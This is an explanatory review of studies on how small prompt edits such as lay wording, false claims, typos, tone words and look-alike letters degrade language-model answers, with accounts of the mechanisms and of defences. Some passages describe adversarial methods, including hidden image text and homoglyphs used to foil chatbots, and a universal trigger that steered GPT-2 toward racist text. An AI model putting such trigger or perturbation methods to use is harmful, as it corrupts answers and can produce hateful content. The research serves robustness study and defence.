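Patients seldom use medical terms, which could lead models to give them worse answers. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) replaced technical terms with everyday ones from a published vocabulary. In a separate test, they put a false health claim before the question, with a note that evidence did not support the claim. They tested four small models on 100 questions from each of three sources: biomedical research questions, medical exam questions, and tweets to sort by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines.

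| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost to everyday wording | Points lost to a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 2.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0% | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.0% | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| **Average** | **63.4%** | **1.4** | **7.2** |

A loss of 1.4 points is reassuring, but in one case, replacing the names of blood tests with everyday wording left two of the four models unable to match the question to the right option.

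False claims reduced accuracy most on the vaccine tweets, by about 12 points on average, compared with 6 on the research questions and 3.5 on the exam questions. When one favourable tweet followed the claim that natural immunity is always better than immunity from a vaccine, all four models misclassified the tweet's attitude. Some models may have mistaken the claim for the start of the tweet, in which case they didn't necessarily believe it.

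Zhao and Yang write that the confidence intervals before and after the false claims don't overlap, but in their table this is true only of Mistral. Requiring no overlap is a stricter test than they needed, since each model answered the same questions both times. GPT-4.1 nano changed its answer to about 58 of the 300 questions and ended with 24 fewer correct. Chance would typically shift the number of correct answers by no more than about eight, so the loss is probably real. Llama's net loss of seven could well be due to chance.

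Outside opinions may sway a model more when they are stated confidently. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o is less accurate when the prompt states someone else's opinion assertively, and recommends hedged wording.

### Which patients get worse advice?

If models react to how people write, some groups of patients may get worse advice than others. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested this on 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. They left out conditions that mainly affect one sex. They made nine types of edit, each representing a group of patients or a formatting error. For example, typos and extra spaces represented people with limited English or little experience of computers. Adding "maybe" and "sort of" represented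 anxious patients, and adding "wow" and "really" represented people who speak dramatically.

GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered each message. The smaller Llama model then read all the replies and recorded whether they advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or have a test or referral. Like the judge models described earlier, a model used this way can be sensitive to wording. But the researchers also ran the unedited messages again and subtracted the changes that occurred without any edits, a control that many other studies lack.

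The table gives the remaining increases, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home. The last column uses only cases where clinicians' answers were available for comparison.

| Edit | Advice changed either way | Changed to "manage at home" | Changed to "manage at home" against clinicians' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
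| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

All of these increases were statistically significant except the 1.0 for typos. Typos changed the advice about as often as extra spaces did, but they did not clearly push it towards less care.

Adding uncertain language may not be a harmless edit, because a patient who "maybe" has chest pain has reported something slightly different. This objection is weaker for colourful language. Someone who is "really" tired sounds more ill, if anything, yet adding such language made the models more likely to recommend staying at home.

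Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so if more patients were wrongly told to stay at home, other mistakes must have become rarer, such as sending people to a clinic unnecessarily. An accuracy score counts all these mistakes equally, even though missing an illness is usually worse than wasting an appointment.

Women fared worse than men. After most edits, the models were more likely to change their advice to women about visiting a clinician, and more likely to wrongly tell them not to go. Extra spaces led to about 7% more erroneous recommendations for women than for men. Advice about managing at home changed more for men, but women were more often wrongly told to stay at home. When the researchers removed all mention of gender and asked each model to guess it, similar gaps appeared between the patients the models classified as women and those they classified as men.

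The evidence on the other groups is indirect because no anxious patients or people with limited English took part, and a Llama model wrote the uncertain and colourful versions. The study tested how models respond to imitations of these styles, which may differ from how such patients write.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested 1,333 cases in the style of medical exams, some of them written as conversations between a patient and a doctor. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7% on average, and every edit lowered it by between 5% and 9%. Oddly, capital letters, lower-case letters and a change of gender all reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount. Some other difference between the original and edited runs might explain part of the drop, and running the unedited cases a second time would show whether it does.

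Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on exam questions, but people then use the models for quite different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is.

People are also inconsistent, so a fair test should compare models with them. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares how 36 medical students and four models judged 800 versions of medical cases. It concludes that changes to gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students', while model-written summaries affected the students more.

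The first conclusion depends on an unsuitable measure, mutual information, which shows how much a decision on the original case reveals about the decision on the edited one. A model that never recommends managing at home is perfectly consistent, but because its answer is the same whatever the case, its mutual information is zero and it looks completely unstable. The models in the study hardly ever recommended managing at home, so their low scores may reflect this tendency more than any sensitivity to wording.

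### Edits that teachers make on purpose

In *Impeding LLM-assisted Cheating in Introductory Programming Assignments via Adversarial Perturbation*, Salim, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to edit programming assignments so that students could still understand them but models could not solve them. The assignments came from the first two computer science courses at the University of Arizona.

The researchers used one code model, CodeRL, to estimate which words most influenced the output, and edited those words in the hope that other models would be affected similarly. The edits included synonyms, look-alike letters and deletions. To hide a deletion from students, they replaced the deleted text with a picture of it. The page looked normal, but the picture was not included when someone copied the text into a chatbot.

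They then paid 30 students who had already passed both courses to solve three assignments each with ChatGPT over a week. All but one used GPT-3.5, and the researchers excluded the one who didn't. Solutions to the original assignments passed 71% of the tests on average. The next table shows the loss as a share of that score, and how many students noticed something unusual.

| Edit | Average loss | Students who noticed |
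|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters throughout | 31% | 14 of 16 |
| Look-alike letters in a few words | 18% | 9 of 13 |
| Names replaced with random words | 16% | 7 of 11 |
| Sentences removed | 10% | 6 of 10 |
| Characters removed | 7% | 7 of 12 |
| Words removed | 0% | 5 of 7 |
| Sentences rephrased | 0% | 1 of 3 |

The abstract instead gives a loss of 77%, which Salim and colleagues calculated by picking the most harmful edit for each of the six assignments after seeing the results. Only about three students worked on each version, so chance could make an edit look powerful. The researchers had also chosen assignments for which at least one edit had worked very well on GPT-3.5. A teacher who applied one of these edits to a new assignment should expect a loss closer to the figures in the table.

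Students noticed the edit in 49 of 72 cases, but they lost almost as much when they noticed (15.0% on average) as when they didn't (15.4%). In 32 of those 49 cases, they relied on ChatGPT to cope with the odd text. Students who rewrote the faulty parts of the program themselves lost nothing, but they had to do some of the work, as the teacher wanted. Look-alike letters in a few words seemed to depend most on going unnoticed, with a loss of 44% when students missed them and 7% when they noticed, but these figures come from only 13 cases.

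Several of the edits preserve the meaning only for a person looking at the page. The model never receives the text in the pictures, so its failure is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording. Hidden changes can also harm honest students, because translation programs and the screen readers blind students use work from the stored text and would present the damaged version.

The method will need regular testing as models improve. When Salim and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same 1,113 edited prompts, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on 281 and worse on 107. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) applies look-alike letters to short theory problems and claims to fool all the popular models. Its method first looks for words or symbols that suggest a model has memorised the problem, then modifies the problem before adding the letters.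 Some failures may therefore come from the unfamiliar problem instead of the letters.

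## Why can a tiny edit change an answer?

Researchers have proposed an explanation for each of several stages at which an edit can act. It can change the tokens a model receives, shift the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, change how the rest of the reply develops, or make it harder for the model to use what it learned in training. These explanations can all be true at once, since a broken token may shift the scores. They conflict only over how much of the damage each one explains.

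Much of the evidence is correlational, meaning that something inside the model changes when the answers get worse. For example, the probes that predicted insecure code read hidden states without altering them, so they couldn't be used to determine what made it insecure. Stronger evidence comes from changing one thing inside the model, or in how it receives the text, and checking whether the answer changes too.

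### Broken words

A typo often replaces one common token with several rarer ones. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "doctor", which is a single token in mBERT's vocabulary, while the misspelling "doctro" is split into "doc" and "tro". Some of these pieces, such as the "sembly" in a misspelled "assembly", are leftovers from building the longer token. *LiteToken* describes them as a possible source of confusion because they seldom appear on their own.

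Tao and colleagues found that changing a character alters more tokens than deleting a word. Typos also affect more words at the same noise level. If one character in ten changes, about 41% of five-letter words will contain a typo, whereas changing one word in ten affects 10% of words. The models Tao's team tested also differed more than twice as much in their response to character noise as in their response to missing words, which makes sense if their tokenisers split typos differently.

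Two experiments tested the effect of tokenisation directly. The 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained differ only in their tokenisers, so large differences in robustness probably come from the tokenisers. Those that keep whole words together tended to be more vulnerable to typos than those that use smaller pieces, which split a misspelled word in much the same way as the correct one. *Broken Tokens?* kept the spelling intact and changed only how the tokeniser split the text. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

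| Model | ARC-Challenge, random splits | MMLU, random splits | MMLU, one token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1 | 11.6 | 24.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 37.4 | 16.3 | 29.1 |

Unusual tokens can therefore make answers worse even when every letter is correct. But Qwen lost only a few points when the splits changed throughout the question, so the unusual tokens created by a typo in one or two words should lower its score very little. A good test would compare a misspelled word with the correct word split into equally rare tokens. If the misspelling did much more harm, the wrong letters would matter more than the tokens. Unusual tokens also can't explain the harm from synonyms and irrelevant sentences, which usually consist of ordinary tokens.

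### Near-ties

Suppose the two leading candidates for the next token have scores, or logits, of 2.0 and 1.9, and no other token comes close. At temperature 1, the leader's probability is

$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{1.9}} \approx 52.5\%$$

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the first has a 52.5% chance of being chosen. An edit that lowers its score by 0.2 gives the second token that 52.5% chance, and greedy decoding picks the second token instead. If the scores were 5.0 and 1.9, the same shift would lower the first token's probability only from 95.7% to 94.8%, and the choice would stay the same. Sampling is also most sensitive to near-ties, because a small change in the scores moves the probabilities most when several candidates have similar scores (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026).

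The exact condition for a change is simple. A rival token *v* overtakes the leader if its score rises, relative to the leader's, by more than the original gap:

$$\Delta z_v - \Delta z_{\text{lead}} > z_{\text{lead}} - z_v$$

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, use this condition to study a disturbance far smaller than a typo. They gave the small model TinyLlama the same 100 mathematics problems in two 16-bit number formats, which round differently. The replies differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens were exactly tied where the replies diverged. Where the replies matched, the median gap between the two leading tokens' scores at comparable positions was 5.9.

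In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) kept one number format and changed only how the computer organised the calculation. Processing prompts in groups of four instead of one at a time changed 69% of replies from the small model Qwen3-0.6B within 128 tokens. Repeating the same calculation on 60 prompts changed no replies. Across three such comparisons, 296 replies diverged, always at a position with a gap of 0.375 or less, although only 11% of positions had a gap that small.

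When Du and colleagues recalculated the final scores more precisely, but only at near-ties, the share of identical replies rose from 41% to 63%. When they used 32-bit precision throughout, all the replies matched. Khan and Kumar R found that a shortcut for generating text changed 61 of 100 replies, but none changed when the program redid the calculation in the standard way at every near-tie. These interventions are good causal evidence that rounding changes replies at near-ties.

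However, none of these experiments edited a prompt. A typo disturbs the scores much more than rounding does and can presumably overturn larger gaps. Near-ties would be a poor explanation for harmful edits if those edits usually changed tokens that had been far ahead. They are already a poor explanation for the effect of EndoUT's phrases, which made the model's normal first word almost impossible.

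### How small chances accumulate

A long reply gives an edit many opportunities to change a token. If each of 500 tokens had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{500} \approx 92\%$$

A ten-token reply would have only a 5% chance of diverging. The assumed rate per token is realistic for rounding in a small model. In one of the comparisons by Khan and Kumar R, 32% of replies had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128, a chance of 0.6% to 0.7% per token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote longer mathematical reasoning, over 90% of replies diverged with a 16-bit format and 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

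Treating the chance of a change at each token as independent is a simplification, because some replies contain many near-ties and others hardly any. Suppose half of the replies had a 1% chance of changing at each token and the other half had no chance. The average chance per token would still be 0.5%, but only about 50% of replies would diverge instead of 92%. Once a token has changed, the later tokens follow from different text, so they are no longer separate chances to diverge from the original reply.

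Two outputs can also be worded differently and give the same answer. A program can use other variable names and still pass the same tests, and a solution to the swan problem can begin "There were 12 swans" or "We start with 12". Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in both number formats for only 26.2% of HumanEval's programming tasks, but the test results were the same for 97.6%. Agreement was weaker in mathematics, where changing the format changed whether the model's answer was right on 19 of 100 problems. Accuracy was still almost the same, at 27% and 28%, because 9 of those problems were correct in only one format and 10 in only the other.

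Accumulation explains variation in answers better than it explains why they get worse. A random change in the generated text can correct an answer as well as spoil it, so if accuracy consistently drops, something else must also be making errors more likely. If accumulation were the main cause, edits should also reduce accuracy more in longer replies. But when Romanou and colleagues had Claude write out its reasoning, which made its replies longer, edits reduced its accuracy slightly less than they did without the written reasoning.

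### Knowledge tied to familiar wording

A tiny edit could make a wrong answer more likely if the model can use its knowledge reliably only in wording like that of its training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* on ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or putting them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have").

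For each version, they trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states. They also asked the model whether each statement was true. The probes' training and test data both included altered statements, so a low score couldn't be explained simply by a probe having been trained only on clean text.

Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the wording was by its perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u<sub>N</sub>*, this is

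$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

A model that gave each token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. In a check of the measure using OLMo, a model whose training data is public, statements with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rarer in that data.

All three methods (two kinds of probe and the direct question) separated simple true statements from false ones almost perfectly for Llama 3.1 8B when the statements had their original wording, with an AUC of at least 0.96. The separation got worse as perplexity rose. It declined about as fast on MMLU questions that the model normally answered correctly, so a correct answer to the standard wording doesn't show that the knowledge is robust.

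These results show a correlation, and a typo also raises perplexity by producing rare tokens, so perplexity can't distinguish the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of broken tokens. The Yoda sentences are more informative, since they kept the words intact and still reduced the separation. But unfamiliarity doesn't explain everything, since translation did considerable harm without noticeably raising perplexity. Some topics with familiar wording, such as US history, were fragile, while electrical engineering held up well despite less familiar wording. Cao and colleagues also found that unusual wordings of a request led to better answers nearly as often as worse ones.

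A useful test would be to train two similar models on the same facts, using a single wording of each fact for one model and many wordings for the other. If both models were equally sensitive to small edits, that would count against the explanation. Haller and colleagues didn't control the training data in this way.

### Shortcuts learned from the prompt

A model can also pick up a misleading cue from the prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models a few labelled examples, such as positive and negative film reviews. They added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to examples with one label, then added it to new texts whose correct label was the opposite one. OPT-13B's accuracy fell by 31 to 35 points on four datasets.

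The sentence did little harm on its own. Adding it only to the examples changed OPT-13B's accuracy by less than 5 points, and adding it only to the new texts changed results by less than 4. The large drop therefore came from the link between the sentence and the label. In a separate test with eight examples, marking just one of them caused a drop.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their results are mixed. On product reviews, the added sentence lowered the smallest OPT model's score by 50 points and the largest's by 35. All the models they tested are from the GPT-2 and OPT families, which are now old.

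The experiment shows that a model can follow a meaningless cue instead of the content, but the researchers planted that cue. An accidental typo isn't paired with a label in the prompt, so shortcuts could explain its effect only if the model had learned a misleading link during training. This seems to have happened with the old classifiers whose triggers matched biases in their dataset.

### One rude, polite or random word

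*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tone affects factual accuracy and looked for related changes inside the model. The researchers added a single word to the end of each of 900 short-answer questions, 300 each from ARC-Easy, GSM8K and MMLU. The words were polite, random or increasingly toxic, with 100 in each group. Seven models, including GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to answer in one token, and the researchers repeated the test with free-form answers.

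The table gives the average loss over the seven models in percentage points.

| Added word | One-token answers | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, such as "kindly" | 1.6 | None (0.2 gained) |
| Random, such as "banana" | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| Mildly toxic, such as "silly" | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Moderately toxic, such as "idiot" | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Highly toxic, such as strong profanity | 4.6 | 1.1 |

Losses grew with toxicity, but random words did more harm than profanity, so tone can't be the whole explanation. Some of the larger losses may come from the answer format. A model limited to one token would have no room left for the answer if it started by reacting to a random word such as "banana", and most of the losses with free-form answers were not statistically significant. Refusals were too rare to explain the larger losses.

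The researchers built attribution graphs for three small models. They used an approximate copy of each model whose internal calculations are made up of more interpretable parts, called features. Each graph records how active each feature is and how much it influences the answer. For each question, the researchers compared the graphs for the different added words. They called the quarter of features whose activity varied least "core" and the quarter that varied most "variant".

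On ARC-Easy, profanity raised the average activity of variant features by 163% and their influence by 70%, while the activity of core features fell by 39%. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that added words may divert the calculation from stable reasoning.

The method almost guarantees the rise in variant activity. A feature that responds to the word "banana" is inactive until someone adds "banana", so it varies a lot and counts as variant. The most active features did match the added words in this way. Influence is a better test because the method did not use it to sort the features, but the change in influence differed little between groups. Averaged over the three benchmarks, influence changed by 49% for variant features, 45% for randomly chosen features and 40% for core features. On MMLU, it changed less for variant features than for core ones.

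The core features may also not reflect the model's reasoning, because the researchers selected them only for being stable. Their activity fell more with polite words (40%) than with random words (32%), even though random words generally reduced accuracy more. Neither fall was statistically significant. The study also lacks an experiment that suppresses the variant features and checks whether the correct answer returns, and the proposed explanation would fail if it didn't.

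### Triggers as locations in a space of meanings

A universal trigger is an odd phrase that affects many different prompts. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a geometric explanation. A model represents text as lists of numbers, which work like coordinates, and texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. A nonsensical trigger might work because its coordinates are close to those of the kind of text the attacker wants.

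Researchers examined a trigger designed to make the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, produce racist text. They averaged the model's final-layer values for the trigger and for groups of sentences, then reduced the resulting 768 coordinates to fewer dimensions. The trigger lay near racist sentences and away from unrelated ones, such as sentences about climate change.

Two other triggers weaken the case that a trigger's location determines the output. One was meant to produce text against vaccination, and the other text supporting the flat-Earth theory. Each lay near sentences on both sides of its debate, and the model sometimes wrote text for the opposite side. Both triggers contained words about their topic, which might be enough to explain their location.

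Subhash and colleagues also changed the order and wording of the racist trigger on a somewhat larger model, OPT-350M. Only 6 of its 24 possible word orders produced coherent racist text, and 5 of those ended with the trigger's one meaningful word, the name of a racial group. These tests changed only the text, whereas a direct test of location would move a harmless phrase's hidden states into the suspect region and see whether the output changed. The account also concerns triggers that steer a model towards a topic, so it may not apply to phrases that make ordinary answers worse.

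### Putting the original values back

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) intervened on hidden states in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*. Their method, CREME, finds the layers where replacing the hidden states from an edited prompt makes the model write a working program again. They tested it on two 7-billion-parameter code models, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder.

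In one example, a prompt asked for 2 to the power *n*, modulo *p*. CodeLlama wrote a correct program, but with the typos "mmodulo" and "numerixs" it multiplied *n* by 2 instead. To find the layer responsible for such a failure, CREME runs both prompts and records their hidden states. At one layer, it replaces the edited prompt's values with the original ones at every token position, then lets the model finish the program. If *A* is the share of programs that pass their tests, the recovery at layer *ℓ* is

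$$R_\ell = \frac{A_{\ell}^{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{edited}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{edited}}}$$

If the original prompt leads to a working program 60% of the time, the edited one 20% and the patched one 50%, the recovery is 75%. CREME repeats this for every layer and picks the one with the highest recovery.

The chosen layers were mostly in the middle and later parts of the models. Layers 28 and 30 accounted for more than 40% of the choices for CodeLlama, while the choices for Qwen clustered around layer 17. For edits such as keyboard slips, synonyms and changes of grammar, the chosen layers were somewhat later, around 30 in CodeLlama and 26 in Qwen.

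This is causal evidence that the altered hidden states contribute to the failures, but weaker evidence about where they start. Replacing the values at every position gives the later layers almost everything they would have received from the original prompt, so recovery is likely at many layers. When several layers tie for the highest recovery, CREME chooses the one where the two prompts' hidden states differ most. Du and colleagues found that rounding differences grow through the layers. If differences caused by typos also grow, the tie-break would favour later layers.

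Liu and colleagues also adjusted weights in the chosen layer to bring the edited prompt's hidden states closer to the original ones. They tested this on 20 kinds of edit and reported pass rates for two: missing prepositions, and a deleted letter combined with a keyboard slip. For those two, the average pass rate for edited prompts rose from 23% to 37%, compared with 69% for the original prompts, so most of the loss remained. The adjustment worked less well on a randomly chosen middle layer, which suggests that the choice of layer matters. The test included only prompts whose pass rate had fallen by at least 30 percentage points, so it provides little evidence about milder failures.

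Restoring the hidden states only at the misspelled word, in an early layer, could help separate the explanations. If this brought back the working program, the misspelled word itself would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be how the model handles the surrounding text.

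## What reduces the damage, and at what cost?

A developer can clean the prompt before it reaches the model, combine the model's answers to several wordings of the prompt, or train the model on altered prompts so that they affect its answers less. The first two methods add work to every request, while training takes more work at the start but little afterwards. CREME also changes the model, by adjusting a single layer, but it recovered only part of the lost answer quality.

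### Cleaning the prompt

The defence that requires the least computation is a short program that deletes zero-width characters and replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones. It needs no extra model calls, but it can undo only the damage those characters cause. It also needs exceptions, because Persian spelling uses a zero-width character and Russian text needs its Cyrillic letters. If it also removes extra spaces, it can break Python code, where indentation matters.

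*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) ran a spelling corrector on text before passing it to classifiers, and recovered most of the accuracy lost to swapped, missing and added letters. But *BERT-Defense* (2021) found that the same corrector, which was trained on simple typos, failed on a wider range of character edits.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a corrector that works without seeing the clean text. It flags words that are rare or to which a small language model assigns a low probability, then replaces each with the most common word within two letter changes. This restored 67% of the damaged words.

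Replacing a typo with the most common nearby word often gives the wrong word. In "12 young sawns", "swans" is two changes away, but so are "saw" and "says", which are much more common. The detector also flags correct words, with a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%. Rare words such as drug names and surnames are presumably most at risk, because the detector uses rarity as one sign of an error. The researchers therefore also tested every version of their defence on clean prompts.

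A spelling corrector can't remove an irrelevant sentence or undo a paraphrase. It may also miss a typo that produces another real word, such as "off" for "of".

### Asking the model to repair the prompt

A language model can use context to guess what a damaged prompt meant. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, using Llama 3 8B and the older Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks. They used a search to choose edits to the instruction, either typos or TextFooler's word substitutions.

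In their main method, self-denoising, the model receives the damaged instruction with some examples of repairs and writes a corrected version. The iterative form repeats this until the instruction stops changing, up to five times. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy that remained with each method.

| Method | Drop from typos | Drop from word substitutions | Average share of the drop removed |
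|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
| Self-denoising, one call | 1.6% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Self-denoising, up to five calls | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44% |
| The same, with a model trained for repairs | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59% |
| Vote over several rewritten instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33% |
| Training on matching hidden states | 5.3% | 11.3% | 34% |
| Replacing words with more predictable ones | 11.0% | 18.2% | None (16% worse) |

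A single repair call removed about four-fifths of the loss from typos but only a quarter of the loss from word substitutions. A misspelled word usually still resembles the original, while a substituted word may not look like an error. TextFooler's substitutions also sometimes change the meaning, and then even a careful reader couldn't recover the original instruction.

The model trained to repair damaged text did best on substitutions. Some of its 2,900 training pairs of damaged and clean texts came from PromptBench, which also supplied the test instructions. This overlap may explain part of its lead.

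A developer needs to repair an instruction only once, even if thousands of questions share it, because they can store the repaired version and reuse it. Repairing users' own questions takes at least one more model call per question. Agrawal and colleagues found that their methods made almost no difference to clean instructions, but they didn't test repairs to questions, where a wrongly "corrected" number or name could change the answer.

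### Five wordings and a vote

A system can also put the same request to the model in several wordings and take the most common answer. Suppose each of five rewordings is independently right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 94\%$$

The 14-point gain from making five times as many calls depends on errors being independent, and real errors aren't. If the model doesn't know a fact, it will probably get the question wrong in every wording. The next table shows a made-up benchmark on which the model is still right 80% of the time, averaged across wordings.

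| Kind of question | Share of the benchmark | Right in one wording | Right by majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Borderline | 30% | 67% | 79% |
| Too hard | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| **All** | **100%** | **80%** | **84%** |

The gain from voting has shrunk from 14 points to about 4, because only the borderline questions can benefit. Voting can even lower accuracy. If the model has a 40% chance of being right in each wording and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the majority will be right only 32% of the time.

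Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, provide evidence that models often repeat an error across wordings. They gave the small model Qwen2.5-3B classification questions in 4 to 15 wordings each. For 93.9% of the questions, more than half of the wordings led to the same answer. But those majority answers had an F1 score of only 59.5 out of 100. (F1 combines how many of the model's positive labels are correct with how many true positives it finds.)

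Voting works better when the wordings change what causes the error. On multiple-choice questions, a model may favour an option because of its position in the list. For tasks with 20 options, *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) averages the model's probabilities over rotations of the list. This reduced the flip rate from 23.0% to 7.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 14.3% to 10.3% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

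### Five methods under one protocol

Most papers test their own defence on their own choice of tasks, so the results are hard to compare. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. It varied only the prompt's format, such as separators, capitals and the style of option labels. For each method, it compared the gap between the best and worst scores across ten formats with the same gap for an ordinary prompt containing two worked examples.

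| Method | Extra cost | Models with a clearly smaller spread | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Almost none | 6 of 8 | Higher |
| Averaging over five templates | Five runs instead of one | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Training | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

Batch calibration corrects a model's general preference for certain answers. For each possible answer *y*, it takes the average log-probability over a batch of *B* questions and subtracts it from the log-probability for the current question *x*:

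$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\Big(\log p(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log p(y \mid x_i)\Big)$$

Suppose the model typically gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30% under a particular format. If "yes" gets only 60% on one question, the calibrated answer is "no", because 60% is lower than usual for "yes".

Batch calibration fails when most of the correct answers really are "yes". When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the tasks so that 90% of the examples belonged to one class, it degraded the most and ranked below the ordinary prompt on average. A fraud detector would have this problem because nearly all transactions are legitimate. The method also works only for tasks with a fixed set of answers, and it needs the model's probabilities.

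Averaging over templates reduced accuracy because one bad template could pull down the average. *Mind Your Format* (2024) had earlier reported that such ensembles generally raised accuracy, but that small ones can suffer from a bad template. Another method, sensitivity-aware decoding, penalises answers whose probabilities vary when random tokens replace parts of the prompt. It also needs several runs per question, and it ranked last on average.

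Seleznyov and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 with a majority vote, which needs only the models' answers but requires paying for extra calls. On ten tasks, voting cut the average spread between formats from 3.2 points to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek, but it raised each model's accuracy by only 0.1 points. One would expect so small a gain if the models make the same mistakes in most formats.

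The way a program reads the answer made a large difference too. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points across formats when the program required the model's written answer to match exactly, but only 1.5 points when the program chose the option with the highest probability. But Hua and colleagues found that probability scoring produced most of the variation. Both methods can fail, so a developer has to check which one works for a given model and prompt.

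### Worked examples that contain noise

If a prompt already contains worked examples, a developer can add noise to them so that they resemble the messy questions users will send. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, tested this with eight examples per prompt. They edited the test question by adding typos, replacing words with synonyms, repeating a sentence or inserting an intermediate result, and varied how many of the examples had the same kind of edit, from none to all eight.

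Editing all eight examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics by an average of 3.5 points compared with clean examples, excluding the typo tests, where accuracy did not improve. The gains ranged from 1.1 to 11.4 points. Zheng and Saparov suggest that models have already seen many typos in training, so a few more examples add little.

This defence needs no extra calls, but the developer has to know which kind of noise to expect. The models are old, and without the defence, synonyms lowered their scores substantially, by about 10 to 12 points for GPT-3.5. Some of those synonyms were strange, as in "She eats three repasts per day".

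### Training on edited prompts

Fine-tuning on edited prompts would be more convenient, since users could write as they like and the system would need only one call. The measured gains are often small. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on a mix in which half of the instructions contained edits. When 75% of the test instructions contained edits, its accuracy on MMLU was 0.5% higher than when it was trained on clean instructions. The two Llama models scored best on clean MMLU prompts after training on edited instructions alone. But on school mathematics, smaller models did better with less noise in the training data.

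Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared training methods more systematically. They trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, each with several prompt templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with unfamiliar tasks. They scored replies with Rouge-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely a reply's wording matches the reference answer.

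Training on many templates helped the two smallest models most. With one template per training batch, the score on the worst template rose from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3-0.6B. But several of the training methods lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on its worst template. After every kind of training, a gap of 40% to 57% remained between the best and worst templates. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since Rouge-L gives lower scores to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer.

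Putting all the templates for a question in the same batch worked less well. A batch produces one combined update to the weights, and different templates often push the same weight in opposite directions. Sadrieh and Štefánik found such conflicts in 57% to 64% of the weights.

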